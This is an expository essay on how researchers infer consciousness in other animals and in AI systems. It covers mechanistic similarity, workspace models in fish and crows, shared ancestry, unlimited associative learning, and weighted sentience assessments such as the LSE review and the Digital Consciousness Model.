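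### When a different mechanism cancels the evidence

Mckilliam gives a more general account of why mechanisms matter. Someone stranded on a desert island could group jet-skis and hot-air balloons together as ways to escape. But she could learn very little about jet-skis by studying balloons, because the group isn't based on how its members work. The exceptions are properties that anything needs to belong to the group. For example, if you learn that some Native Americans used strings of wampum as money, you can infer that wampum was durable and hard to come by, because money doesn't work well if it rots or if anyone can pick it up on a beach.

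The markers of consciousness also define a group, which is everything with the relevant abilities. Mckilliam asks whether everything in this group must have experiences, and considers two ways to show that it must. The first is to analyse the concepts, as we do when we work out that bachelors must be unmarried. But people seem able to imagine, without contradiction, a zombie with all the abilities and no experience. The second is to investigate creatures that have the markers but work very differently from us. But we would first have to know that these creatures were conscious, and we could infer that from the markers only if experience were necessary for having them, which is what we were trying to show.

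Mckilliam concludes that the markers are evidence of consciousness only if they show that a creature has the same kind of processing that produces them in us. Suppose an animal has the whole cluster of abilities and loses it under masking, but its brain has only one mode of processing, whereas ours has separate conscious and unconscious modes. The markers would then no longer be good evidence that the animal was conscious, but this would not show that it was unconscious, just as finding that a fuel gauge is stuck does not show that the tank is empty.

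His claim that profound differences sever the link between behaviour and experience may be too strong. Suppose a biologist is 30% confident that the right cognitive organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever the creature is made of. If she is sure that an octopus has this organisation, she should be at least 30% confident that it is conscious, however strange its neurons are. If she is only 2% confident that the right behaviour is enough, then behaving like us gives her very little reason to think that an animal with a different cognitive organisation is conscious. The more likely it is that consciousness depends on the level at which a difference occurs, the more evidence that difference removes.

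### Three mousetraps

Mckilliam borrows a standard from the philosophers of science David Kaplan and Carl Craver. A model describes a system's mechanism only if its parts correspond, at least roughly, to the system's components, activities and organisation. By this standard, two systems made of different materials can have similar mechanisms, provided the same cognitive model maps onto both. Philosophers of mind, by contrast, have often assumed that a robot's mechanism differs from a human's simply because silicon differs from living tissue.

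He illustrates this with mousetraps. A simple model of a mousetrap has a part that detects the mouse and a part that detains it. In a snap trap, a trigger detects the mouse and a spring-loaded bar detains it. Someone Mckilliam was camping with made a different trap by pushing a stick through a beer can, covering the can in peanut butter and balancing it on top of a bucket. When a mouse climbed onto the can, the can spun and tipped it into the bucket. The can detected the mouse and the bucket detained it, so the model fits this trap too. A glue trap attracts mice with a meaty scent and holds them with glue, but arguably has no part that detects them, so the model does not fit.

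The standard requires more than the same result, since all three traps catch mice, but it doesn't require the same parts, since a beer can is nothing like a spring-loaded bar. An octopus could therefore have a global workspace without having a cortex. To show that it does, researchers would have to find parts of its nervous system that select, sustain and distribute information, not just show that it behaves as if it had them.

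The standard is useful, but it doesn't tell researchers which model to use. A model that mentions a spring fits only the snap trap, while one that mentions only a part that detains mice fits all three. This is Shevlin's specificity problem again. Allowing a rough correspondence complicates this further, because someone determined to fit the glue trap into the model could say that the glue detects a mouse when the mouse steps on it.

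### Which level explains why the markers occur together?

Philosophers have often chosen a level of description by relying on intuitions about whether imaginary robots or aliens would be conscious. Mckilliam distrusts these intuitions because nothing has ever corrected them. A chess champion's intuitions about moves, by contrast, are reliable because winning and losing have corrected them. He suggests asking instead which level of description best explains why the markers of consciousness occur together.

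Suppose that trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning and cross-modal learning all failed at the same degree of masking in monkeys, crows and octopuses. A cognitive model in which all three abilities depend on a single stage with limited capacity could explain this in every species, whereas a model that required a layered cortex could explain it only in the monkeys. If the abilities instead failed together only in animals with a cortex, even though crows and octopuses seemed to have the same limited stage, the neural details would matter more. Researchers could make this comparison without first knowing which animals were conscious.

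The test may favour cognitive models, however, because models pass it by explaining abilities. In Block's example of the two computers, the shared program might best explain why addition and subtraction go wrong together in both machines, but that would not show that both contain fluid. If experience is like the fluid, then the level that best explains an animal's abilities is not the level that determines whether it has experiences. Mckilliam claims only that success at the cognitive level would give us a principled reason to think that neural details may be inessential. That seems right, but the strength of that reason depends on the assumption that experience goes with whatever explains the cluster.

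Mckilliam adds that more detailed models may explain more of the markers. A model that includes the human language system can explain why people are able to describe what they consciously see, which a model of broadcast alone cannot. If the best model were the one that explained the most markers, adding language would improve the model but exclude every other animal. Researchers therefore have to balance the number of markers a model explains against the number of species in which it explains them. Their choice of markers also affects the comparison, because including verbal report favors the more detailed model.

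### A workspace in the fish brain

Mckilliam thinks that the global workspace model fits the fish brain reasonably well, even though fish have no neocortex. He relies on Zacks and Jablonka (2023), who argue in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* that the main hub of the fish workspace is the counterpart of the hippocampus, which is important for memory in mammals. This hub combines smell with sight, hearing and the sensing of water movements, and receives information from systems that evaluate things as good or bad. It is also the main route from the upper part of the forebrain towards the areas that control movement. This could make it a bottleneck that lets through only a little information at a time.

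Zacks and Jablonka compare the brains of mammals and fish roughly as follows.

| Part of the model | Mammals | Fish |
|---|---|---|
| Main hubs | areas of the neocortex | the hippocampus's counterpart |
| Memory for events | hippocampus, separate from the main hubs | the same structure as the main hub |
| Senses | mainly areas of the neocortex | smell in the forebrain, the other senses mainly in the midbrain |
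| Evaluation | several centres, some in the neocortex | several centres, none in a neocortex |
| Attention | a separate system | competition within the other systems |
| Ignition | a central prediction of the theory | apparently not yet investigated |

The wiring supports the idea of a hub, but the last row, on ignition, matters most. Workspace theorists use ignition, the sudden spread of activity through the workspace, to distinguish conscious from unconscious perception in humans. Zacks and Jablonka know of no studies that have looked for it in fish, but they predict that researchers will find it, especially during difficult learning tasks. A direct test would be to record from the hub while a fish detects some faint stimuli and misses others.

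To make the model fit, they also had to remove its separate system for attention, split the senses and the evaluation of stimuli between several systems, and merge the workspace with memory for events. As with the glue trap, we can ask whether the result is still the same model. The merger also makes the human evidence harder to apply. People with severe damage to the hippocampus have great difficulty forming new memories but are still conscious, so the hippocampus cannot be the hub of the human workspace. Zacks and Jablonka suggest that the workspace and the memory system separated later in evolution, as the neocortex added further layers of processing. This is plausible if consciousness depends on function, but someone who thinks it depends on a particular structure could reply that fish lack that structure.

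### What the crows add

The evidence for birds is better. In a 2020 experiment, Nieder and colleagues recorded single neurons in two crows while showing them stimuli faint enough to miss. Soon after a stimulus appeared, the neurons' activity mainly reflected its physical intensity. Later, their activity predicted whether the crow would report seeing it. Because the crows had to wait for a cue before they knew how to respond, this later activity was not simply preparation for a movement.

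The experiment is relevant to the dispute about fish because crows have no layered neocortex. *The conscious crow*, a commentary on the experiment, says that the findings seem to refute the claim that consciousness requires a cortex. However, in the same issue of *Science*, Stacho and colleagues reported that sensory areas of the bird forebrain contain circuits much like those of the mammalian cortex, with horizontal layers and vertical columns. Consciousness may therefore still originate in cortex-like circuits. But Nieder and colleagues recorded outside these sensory areas, in a region that, according to the commentary, is the largest of several hubs connecting many specialised parts of the bird's forebrain, in an arrangement very similar to the mammalian one. The commentary adds that global workspace theory has never explicitly required a cortex.

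Crows therefore meet Mckilliam's standard more convincingly than fish do, because researchers have found both suitable wiring and activity that fits the workspace model. The experiment makes Key's principle harder to apply, since it suggests that different structures can perform similar functions. It does not solve Block's problem, because crows may have the function without the experience if consciousness depends on the human kind of neural circuit.

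### Machines that have the markers

Artificial systems are the extreme case, because they can share our behaviour while sharing almost none of our biology. Michel imagines a simple robot that moans when damaged, protects the damaged part and runs away. Its programmer built it to do these things, which fully explains its behaviour. Similarly, a language model, a program that learns to continue text written by people, can describe pain convincingly because its training text contains many descriptions of pain. Markers are weaker evidence when someone has built or trained a system to show them. Octopuses did not learn to avoid a painful chamber by imitating people, so their behaviour does not have this particular weakness.

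Negro and Mudrik list two hypothetical tests by the philosopher Susan Schneider. In one, engineers train a system on data containing no discussion of the nature of consciousness and see whether it still speculates about consciousness. In the other, surgeons replace the part of a person's brain that processes colour with a silicon chip that does the same job, and the person says whether she still experiences colour. The first test addresses the concern that a system may only be imitating what people say about consciousness. The second faces Block's problem, because if the chip does the same job, she will say that she still sees colours whether or not she experiences them.

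In a 2023 report, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed checking a system's internal organisation for indicators drawn from several theories of consciousness, including a limited-capacity workspace and broadcast from it to specialised systems. The more indicators a system has, the more likely they consider it to be conscious. The 2025 version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, also treats the indicators as a way to adjust our confidence, not as a pass-or-fail test. Mckilliam notes that the 2023 report assumes the right computations are enough for consciousness. Someone who rejects that assumption could accept every finding about a system's organisation and still think the system has no experiences.

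In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported finding workspace-like structure in a language model. Such a match is better evidence than anything the program writes about its feelings, provided its developers did not design or train it to have that structure. If the parts of the workspace model corresponded to parts of the program, and disrupting the structure removed several of the abilities that masking removes in humans, the program would meet Mckilliam's standard for the workspace model. Meeting that standard would not show that the workspace model is detailed enough, or that a workspace running on computer chips produces experience. A crow with an equally good match would be a stronger candidate because it has neurons and, apart from the language the program learned from people, would resemble us wherever the program did.

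## Does shared ancestry show which similarities count?

Shared ancestry with humans gives crows another advantage over language models as candidates for consciousness. Biologists call a similarity between species *homologous* if the species inherited it from a common ancestor, and *convergent* if they evolved it separately. A human arm and a bat's wing are homologous as forelimbs, while the wings of bats and bees are convergent. If relatives tend to inherit the causes of a behaviour along with the behaviour, homologous similarities may be better evidence of consciousness than convergent ones.

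### Counting changes on a family tree

In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (2000), the philosopher Elliott Sober adapts a method biologists use to reconstruct family trees. Sparrows and robins have wings, but crocodiles don't. If their ancestors had no wings, a tree that makes sparrows and robins the closest relatives is more parsimonious, because it requires wings to evolve only once, whereas a tree that pairs robins with crocodiles requires at least two changes.

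Suppose that humans and chimpanzees both nurse injured limbs, but an early ancestor of both did not. Humans do it because the injury hurts, but some mechanism without pain could produce the same behaviour. If pain is the cause in both species, it could have evolved once, before their lineages split. If chimpanzees have the other mechanism, two mechanisms had to evolve. Parsimony therefore favours the hypothesis that chimpanzees feel pain. Negro and Mudrik give a version of this argument for consciousness in general, on the assumption that it is a biological kind.

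Morgan's Canon, the rule that we should prefer explanations that use lower psychological processes, counts against inferring similar minds from shared ancestry. Morgan thought the simplest hypothesis was that animals are just like us, and he meant his rule to counteract it. Sober objects that the rule makes us less likely to credit animals with states they lack only by making us more likely to deny them states they have.

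The advantage of the shared cause disappears if the history is different:

| History | Changes if both feel pain | Changes if only humans do |
|---|---|---|
| The ancestor lacked the behaviour, and both species inherited it from a later common ancestor | 1 | 2 |
| The ancestor already had the behaviour, without pain | 1 | 1 |
| The two species evolved the behaviour separately | 2 | 2 |
| The behaviour is homologous, but its neural basis differs between the species | 2 | 2 |

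Sober mentions the second case only in a footnote, but it matters a great deal for pain. Nematode worms and rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain can learn to avoid things, so avoidance without pain may be very old. If so, felt pain required one evolutionary change whether it evolved before or after our lineage split from the chimpanzees', so we cannot tell which by counting changes.

### How much a relative's case should count

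Sober does not treat parsimony as valuable in itself. He defends it with three assumptions about evolution. A descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor lacked it, no outcome is certain or impossible, and lineages evolve independently after they split. If M is the painful mechanism and A the alternative, it follows that

Pr(humans have M | chimpanzees have M) > Pr(humans have M | chimpanzees have A)

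The human case is therefore evidence about chimpanzees. How strong that evidence is depends on how reliably lineages preserve the mechanism. Suppose the last common ancestor was equally likely to have M or A, and each lineage had a 90% chance of ending up with whichever the ancestor had. Learning that humans have M then raises the probability that chimpanzees do from 50% to 82%. For a more distant relative, with a 60% chance of preservation in each lineage, the probability rises only to 52%. If the ancestor had just a 10% chance of having M, and preservation was 90%, the human case would raise the probability for chimpanzees from 18% to 50%. The human case can therefore still be evidence if avoidance without pain may have come first, though it supports a weaker conclusion.

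These figures are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could replace them with real ones. Sober admits that his argument doesn't show how strong the evidence is or whether the final probability exceeds a half. We also need at least tentative opinions about who has a mental state to judge whether it is heritable. Sober replies that he is asking only whether our own case should change our estimate, not how someone who knew nothing about other minds could start forming one. Close relatives are a better guide than distant ones only if we make a further assumption, such as that evolution has proceeded at similar rates in the different branches.

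### Chimpanzees, octopuses and bees

This argument works well for chimpanzees, because much of their response to injury is plausibly homologous with ours, and so are their brains. But Sober requires that there be no known *relevant* neural differences. A chimpanzee's brain is much smaller than ours, for example, and the family tree doesn't show whether that matters for pain.

The argument also cannot show whether chimpanzees have abilities that they have not shown in their behaviour. Sober's example is having beliefs about beliefs. Suppose an ancestor had neither this ability nor the simpler ability to have beliefs about the world, which must evolve first. Each ability must then evolve at least once, whether chimpanzees have both or only the simpler one, so the minimum number of changes is two either way. To settle this, researchers would have to find chimpanzee behaviour that requires beliefs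 about beliefs. If a higher-order theory of consciousness is right, the dispute about chimpanzee consciousness may depend on such an ability. Parsimony may not settle that dispute either, since people have offered parsimony arguments on both sides, according to *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015).

Octopuses and bees fall under the third row of the table. Their last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago and probably lacked their flexible learning. Vertebrates, some arthropods and some cephalopods appear to have this learning, while sea slugs, segmented worms and nematodes appear to lack it. Counting only these groups, three separate origins require three changes, but a single origin requires at least four (one gain and three losses). If closer study of neglected animals showed that sea slugs and segmented worms also have such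 learning, a single origin would need only two changes, and the octopus's learning would probably be homologous with ours. Even then, the great differences between octopus nervous systems and ours would block the argument, as in the fourth row.

We can't use shared ancestry to infer from our own case what lies behind an octopus's learning, but this isn't evidence that octopuses lack consciousness. Sober would treat the octopus much as he treats an extraterrestrial, and ask what mental states best explain its behaviour without relying on what causes ours. That may work for memory or planning, but it works less well for experience if Mckilliam is right that a being with no experiences of its own could explain the octopus's behaviour without mentioning experience.

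### What convergence could show

Convergence can also show what a function requires. Birds, bats and bees evolved flight separately. All of them have surfaces that generate lift, but only birds have feathers, so flight requires lift but not feathers. A biologist who had seen only birds might not have known this. Similarly, if vertebrates, bees and octopuses evolved consciousness separately, whatever they share would be a good candidate for what consciousness requires.

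The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich (2025) suggests in *Consciousness at sea* that several independent origins of consciousness might support general conclusions about when it evolves. If it arose only once, whether with human language or with life itself, biologists would have a sample of one. But we can't observe consciousness in bees the way we can observe flight in bats. Convergence can therefore show that flexible learning doesn't require a cortex, but it can't show the same for consciousness.

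Knowing that an ability is useful also doesn't show whether consciousness contributes to it. Mikhalevich imagines that all feathers are blue because of some quirk of development. Blueness would then accompany flight in every bird without contributing to it. Consciousness might likewise be a by-product of the way vertebrates evaluate things as good or bad, and an octopus that evolved evaluation separately might not be conscious. If researchers knew what consciousness evolved to do, they could look for it in lineages that faced similar pressures. But to find that out, they need to compare species, which requires reliable markers of consciousness.

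### Ladders, measures and the boundaries of traits

Mikhalevich thinks researchers prioritise homology partly because of an old picture of evolution as a ladder towards humans. Early comparative neurobiologists believed that the forebrain had developed in stages, culminating in the human cerebrum. They therefore thought birds' brains were too small and too differently organised for sophisticated thought. She suggests that this mistake took longer to correct because people expected the evidence against it to come from structures homologous with the mammalian cortex.

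A ranking of subsystems can contain the same mistake, such as placing self-monitoring above emotional evaluation because it is more elaborate in humans or evolved later. Neither fact shows that self-monitoring has more to do with experience. Mikhalevich also warns against assuming that consciousness must be complex because we value our own so highly. Her criticism doesn't apply to Sober, who relies on homology because common ancestry can make two species' mental states correlated, not because human structures are superior. He gives humans a special place in his argument only because we know something about our own mental states.

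Her second problem is that researchers have no agreed way to measure consciousness across species. Mindreading, the ability to attribute mental states to others, poses a similar difficulty. Nobody knows exactly what it would look like in every species, so it is unclear what results to expect from an animal that has it. Ranking subsystems also requires comparable measures. If animal A scores 0.8 for broadcast and animal B scores 0.3, the difference means little unless the tests measured the same function in both. Scientists improved the concept of temperature and the thermometer together, and Anil Seth expects the same to happen with consciousness. Mikhalevich thinks researchers will have to adjust their evolutionary theory as well as their theories and measurements of consciousness.

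The third problem is deciding what counts as one trait. If we defined flight by the mechanics of birds' bodies, bats and bees wouldn't count as flying. We would make the same mistake by defining broadcast by its human form. Mikhalevich describes three ways to divide organisms into traits. Biologists can use observable features, but these give little guidance about where one trait ends and another begins. They can instead group features that natural selection favoured for the same function. Broadcast and emotional evaluation might then be one trait, if selection favoured both because together they help an animal choose what to do. Or biologists can divide traits differently for different research purposes, so the two might be one trait for one project and two for another. Evolutionary biology thus doesn't remove the hidden weighting that comes from how researchers divide up the mind.

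Sea slugs and their relatives have a circuit that labels incoming signals as rewarding or aversive and helps them learn. Researchers could agree about how this circuit evolved and still disagree about whether the animals feel anything. They might disagree about *valence*, the positive or negative character of a mental state. On one view, valence is itself a felt quality, so any animal with valence is conscious. Emotional evaluation would then be enough for consciousness, at least if it always involves valence, and sea slugs would be conscious if their circuit's labelling amounts to valence. Carruthers defends another view, that valence represents how good or bad something is for the animal and that this representation need not be felt. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt suspect that the circuit has too few neurons for feeling. Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests that evaluation becomes feeling once an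 animal can learn freely from the effects of its own actions, and Mikhalevich thinks the circuit seems to meet this criterion.

### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have proposed a marker of consciousness that requires no likeness to the human brain. They modelled their approach on research into the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree that certain capacities, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction, are together enough for it. Tibor Gánti and others identified a single property, *unlimited heredity*, that could not have arisen without all of these capacities. DNA provides unlimited heredity because it allows more variations than a lineage could ever produce. Such a property is a *transition marker*, meaning that evidence of it is evidence that a transition, here from non-living to living things, is complete.

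Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, apply this idea to experience. They list eight hallmarks that they think most researchers would accept as jointly sufficient for consciousness in living organisms:

- broadcast of information to many systems
- binding of features into objects
- selective attention
- representation of the world and the body
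- integration of information over time
- evaluation
- agency and embodiment
- a distinction between self and other.

Their proposed marker is *unlimited associative learning*, which adds five features to simpler forms of learning. The animal can learn about a compound stimulus, such as a black-and-yellow object that buzzes and has a particular smell. It can learn about stimuli that are new to it. It can build long chains of associations through second-order conditioning, in which it learns about one stimulus through its association with another it has already learned about. It can link events separated by a gap in time, as in trace conditioning. It can quickly revise the value it gives to a stimulus or an action. Birch and colleagues argue that an animal could not have evolved all these abilities without the eight hallmarks. For instance, it has to bind the buzzing object's features together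 to learn about the object as a whole.

They think unlimited associative learning is found in most vertebrates, in some arthropods (including honeybees), and in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. This suggests three separate origins of consciousness. However, they knew of no study that had tested the full set of abilities in one species. In honeybees and fruit flies, the evidence for learning about new compound stimuli came from vision, while the evidence for second-order conditioning came from smell. Two separate, more limited mechanisms might therefore explain the results.

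The proposal makes testable predictions. The five kinds of learning should tend to develop together, occur in the same species and be impaired together by brain damage. Damage to the hippocampus impairs trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats, so it should also impair second-order conditioning to some extent. In humans, masking should prevent all five kinds but leave simpler kinds of learning intact. This last prediction is uncertain because the results for masked trace conditioning conflict.

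### Objections to the marker

Irvine (2021), in *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker*, argues that much of the marker simply restates the hallmarks as learning tasks. Trace conditioning tests for integration over time, and learning from rewards tests for evaluation. Other hallmarks, such as agency and the distinction between self and other, seem to her to have more to do with how an animal represents its own moving body in space. She would give these a separate marker. Researchers would then need to decide what to say about an animal that had only one of the two markers. Irvine is untroubled by this, and suggests there may be several evolutionary routes to consciousness, and perhaps several types of it. *Learning and the biology of consciousness*, a commentary by Godfrey-Smith, likewise accepts that the hallmarks matter but gives learning a more limited role.

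Other critics deny that the hallmarks are enough. Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal, in *The Extra Ingredient*, think consciousness also requires a higher-order state. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *The learning-consciousness connection*, reply with the case of someone who sees a blue sky but thinks she is seeing a red one. If her experience is blue, her thought seems irrelevant to it. If it is red, thoughts determine what experiences are like, although we can see far more shades than we have concepts for. This is a serious problem for some higher-order theories, but a theorist could answer that the higher-order state only marks a perception as reliable. Birch and colleagues doubt that such a view is really a higher-order theory, but are open to including such marking in their own account.

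Carruthers and Masciari raise a version of the specificity problem. Even if the eight capacities are enough for consciousness in their full human form, nobody agrees on how far each can be pared down. Birch and colleagues propose removing the parts of human processing that are "fairly clearly dispensable", such as language, inner speech, rational planning and understanding other minds. They believe the simple architecture needed for unlimited associative learning would remain and would still be enough. Adults who have recovered from a loss of language can describe what it was like, which supports removing language. Birch and colleagues admit that the case for removing the understanding of other minds is weaker.

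This is hard to reconcile with Birch's own criticism of workspace theory, that human evidence cannot tell us how many consumer systems we may remove. The three authors say they disagree on some points. *Evolutionary Transition Markers and the Origins of Consciousness* argues that the proposal needs a commitment to some mechanism of consciousness, because it otherwise can't distinguish a genuine cluster of properties from mere clutter. Mikhalevich makes a related point about broadcast, the hallmark closest to workspace theory. Broadcast may well be useful because it makes information available for choosing actions, but that doesn't show consciousness contributes anything to the choice.

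Mikhalevich also objects to Ginsburg and Jablonka describing the later appearance of imagination, and then of human symbolic thought, as further major transitions. In evolutionary theory, a major transition produces a new kind of individual out of formerly independent ones, as when single cells joined to form bodies. Imagination does nothing like that, so she suspects that the sequence is another ladder with humans at the top. The criticism seems fair, but the marker doesn't depend on the sequence.

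### Does the marker still take humans as its measure?

Unlimited associative learning gives researchers a standard for which similarities count. Under this standard, they ignore speech and the presence of a cortex, and look for specific kinds of learning that a bee or an octopus might show in its own way. Because the standard requires all eight hallmarks, researchers don't have to rank them, but they also can't use it to judge whether an animal with only six is conscious. Birch and colleagues say that lacking unlimited associative learning is not evidence that an animal isn't conscious. If, as they predict, the five kinds of learning occur together, few animals will have only some of them. Otherwise, anyone comparing such animals will have to decide which hallmarks matter more.

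The standard depends on humans more than it first appears to. Birch and colleagues drew the hallmarks largely from work on human consciousness, and they say the evidence connecting this learning with experience has to come from humans. This isn't necessarily a fault. *The Explanandum*, a chapter on animal consciousness, argues that an investigation can start with humans without making them the model for every other species. For example, we can say that a mole sees fewer colours than we do without treating it as a colour-blind human.

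But starting from humans limits what researchers can learn about the hallmarks. As with the workspace's consumer systems, the best evidence that a hallmark is unnecessary for consciousness would come from people who lack it but can still report their experiences.

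## How do assessments of particular animals weigh the evidence?

Legislators have to decide which animals to protect long before researchers have tested most species for unlimited associative learning or any other single marker. Their advisers usually list several kinds of evidence and then need a way to reach a verdict from them. In 2021 the British government was considering whether animal welfare law should cover cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and decapods (crustaceans such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps), and it commissioned a review from the London School of Economics (LSE).

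### Eight criteria and a counting rule

*Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 300 studies to assess whether these animals are *sentient*, meaning that they have feelings such as pain, hunger or pleasure. Feelings are experiences, so a sentient animal is conscious. Birch and colleagues graded their confidence that each group of animals meets each of eight criteria. The table below gives the grades for four of the ten groups.

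| Criterion | Octopuses | Squid | True crabs | Lobsters and crayfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | very high | high | high | high |
| 2. Brain regions that integrate the senses | very high | very high | very high | very high |
| 3. Nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | high | high | low | low |
| 4. Painkillers or the body's own chemicals change the response to harm | high | low | very high | very high |
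| 5. Weighing a threat against a reward | medium | medium | low | low |
| 6. Flexible protection of an injured body part | very high | low | very high | low |
| 7. Associative learning about harm | very high | high | high | medium |
| 8. Seeking out painkillers when injured | high | low | very low | very low |
| **Criteria met with at least high confidence** | **7** | **4** | **5** | **3** |

The grades reflect both the amount and the quality of the evidence. Part of the evidence that octopuses meet the third criterion comes from Crook, who found that acid in an arm caused continuing activity in the nerves leading to the brain, and that a local anaesthetic stopped it. A low grade means the evidence is thin, not that the animals probably fail the criterion. No grade indicates high confidence that a group fails a criterion.

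The overall verdict depends on how many criteria a group meets with high or very high confidence. Seven or eight amount to "very strong" evidence of sentience, five or six to "strong" evidence, three or four to "substantial" evidence, and two to "some" evidence. With one or none, sentience is "unknown or unlikely", depending on whether researchers have looked for the missing features and failed to find them. By this count, the evidence is very strong for octopuses, strong for true crabs, and substantial for squid and lobsters.

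Birch and colleagues recommended that British welfare law treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient. According to LSE, their findings persuaded the government to extend its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to both groups. The bill became law in 2022 and set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare when making policy. It did not ban any practice, including boiling lobsters alive, which Birch and colleagues wanted to end wherever a more humane method was available. Cooper, Tinarwo and Ventura (2022) argue in *Decapods as food, companions and research animals* that recognising sentience has implications for how farms and fisheries slaughter decapods, and should give people who keep them a greater duty of care.

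### Why count the criteria equally?

Birch and colleagues think some criteria matter more than others. They find the eighth particularly compelling, but think nociceptors could only be a small part of the case, because an animal can detect harm without feeling anything. They decided against giving each criterion a numerical weight because the weights would be partly arbitrary. But counting how many criteria an animal meets weights them all equally, and that choice also needs a defence.

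The best defence is that some of the results do not depend on how the criteria are weighted. True crabs meet five criteria, and octopuses meet those five and two more, so octopuses rank higher under any set of positive weights. The ranking of crabs above squid does depend on the weights. Both meet the first, second and seventh criteria, but crabs also meet the fourth (drug responses) and sixth (wound care), while squid also meet the third (a nerve pathway to the brain). Squid would rank higher for someone who gave the third criterion more weight than the fourth and sixth combined.

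The criteria also overlap. An animal can't have pathways connecting nociceptors to integrative brain regions unless it has both nociceptors and such regions, so any animal that meets the third criterion also meets the first two. Anatomy alone is therefore enough for "substantial" evidence, and it supplies three of the squid's four points. In her foreword to the review, the psychologist Nicola Clayton wonders whether the fourth and eighth criteria tend to go together, since both concern painkillers. The new list does remove one overlap by combining opioid receptors and the effects of painkillers, which were separate entries in an influential 1991 list by Smith and Boyd.

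A count of well-supported criteria partly reflects how much researchers have studied a group. Nautiluses and penaeid shrimps, which few people have studied, meet only one criterion each. Birch and colleagues still recommended protecting them, because the law already protects every mammal even though much of the evidence comes from laboratory rats. This seems fair, but it means that the count supports protecting only the best-studied animals, and that protecting the rest depends on assuming they are like their better-studied relatives.

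The authors checked their list against two easier cases. Rats would meet all eight criteria, and jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any. This check can expose a bad list, but it can't determine how much weight each criterion deserves, since even a trait that nobody considers evidence of sentience, such as having a liver, would separate rats from jellyfish.

The review's practical purpose is another defence of its count. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 lets ministers extend protection to invertebrates once they are "satisfied, on the basis of scientific evidence", that the animals can feel pain or suffer. Ministers need a simple rule for this that others can check, and Birch and colleagues describe theirs as a rule of thumb. The count can help ministers decide when to act, but it does not show that an animal with six points is more likely to be conscious than one with five.

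### What counts as a similar brain?

Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, tried to cover a much wider range of evidence. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know which animals' welfare it should care about. He found no theory of consciousness satisfying, so he compiled a table of about forty features that might indicate consciousness. Its columns included humans, chimpanzees, cows, chickens, rainbow trout, a crab, fruit flies, the bacterium *E. coli* and the network of neurons in the human gut.

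Muehlhauser left most of the table empty and warned that he had filled in the rest hastily. He also didn't assign weights to the features. He wrote that a full study would have to argue for each weight, and that some might be close to zero. Counting the rows equally would have given a great deal of weight to pain, because about a dozen of them concern detecting or responding to harm.

Another factor in his estimates was how similar an animal's brain is to a human one. He added an appendix to clarify how he judged this "neuroanatomical similarity", and the figures in his table show why the phrase needs clarifying:

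- *Brain mass.* A human brain weighs about 1,509 grams, a cow's 480 and a chimpanzee's 385, so the cow is closer to us than the chimpanzee is.
- *Brain size relative to body size.* On one standard measure, humans score 7.6 and chimpanzees 2.35. Muehlhauser included the measure even though he thought it was falling out of favour.
- *Number of neurons.* A human brain has about 86 billion and a chicken's about 221 million. The human gut has about 400 million, so it is closer to a human brain than a chicken's brain is.
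- *Having a neocortex.* Cows and chimpanzees both have one, and chickens and trout do not.

Each of these is a reasonable definition of a similar brain. To dismiss the result about the gut, we have to say that the number of neurons matters less than what they do or how they are connected. This claim about what consciousness depends on is plausible, but brain measurements alone can't establish it.

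Muehlhauser concluded that mammals, birds and fish are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects are unlikely to be. He called his probabilities "made-up" and hard to justify. He didn't give weights for the different kinds of evidence, so a reader who disagrees about insects can't tell which part of the evidence they disagree with him about.

He also raises a problem with using human evidence to set the weights. The usual way of ranking markers of consciousness in animals gives more weight to things people only ever do consciously than to things they sometimes do without awareness. This assumes that people rarely or never have experiences they cannot introspect or report. Few researchers accept such hidden experiences, but if people do have them, what looks like unconscious performance might involve experience, and the lower weight would be a mistake.

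### Giving weights to rival views

Researchers can also give weights to different views of consciousness and assess an animal by the features that matter under each view. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind, built mostly at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The researchers designed it to assess artificial systems but also applied it to chickens and humans.

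The model includes 13 "stances" on consciousness. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory. Others are looser ideas, such as the view that anything resembling living organisms in many ways is likely to be conscious. Each stance specifies which of 20 general features, such as attention or self-modelling, are evidence of consciousness, and how strong that evidence is. The features are broken down into 206 more specific indicators. Two experts estimated the probability that chickens have each indicator, and the researchers themselves made the estimates for humans.

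The Bayesian calculation starts with a prior probability of one in six that a system is conscious, and raises or lowers this figure according to how much more common each feature should be in conscious systems than in others. For example, "strong support" initially means eight times as common, and "overwhelming support" fifty times. Nobody has measured these ratios, so Shiller and colleagues judged the strength of support using the literature and advice from specialists.

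Starting from one in six, the probability that chickens are conscious rose on every stance, but by very different amounts. It reached only 0.20 on the higher-order stance, compared with 0.82 on a stance that emphasises goal-directed control of a body. For humans, the lowest figure was 0.60 and the highest 0.96. The researchers then combined the stances in two ways:

| | All stances equal | Weighted by experts |
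|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chickens | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The expert weights came from 13 consciousness researchers, who rated how plausible they found each stance. The weights barely changed the results because the experts disagreed so much that their average ratings were fairly even. The choice of stance still matters, since someone who accepted only the higher-order stance would get 0.20 for chickens. It can also affect which of two systems scores higher. Language models from 2024 scored higher than chickens on two of the 13 stances and lower on the other 11.

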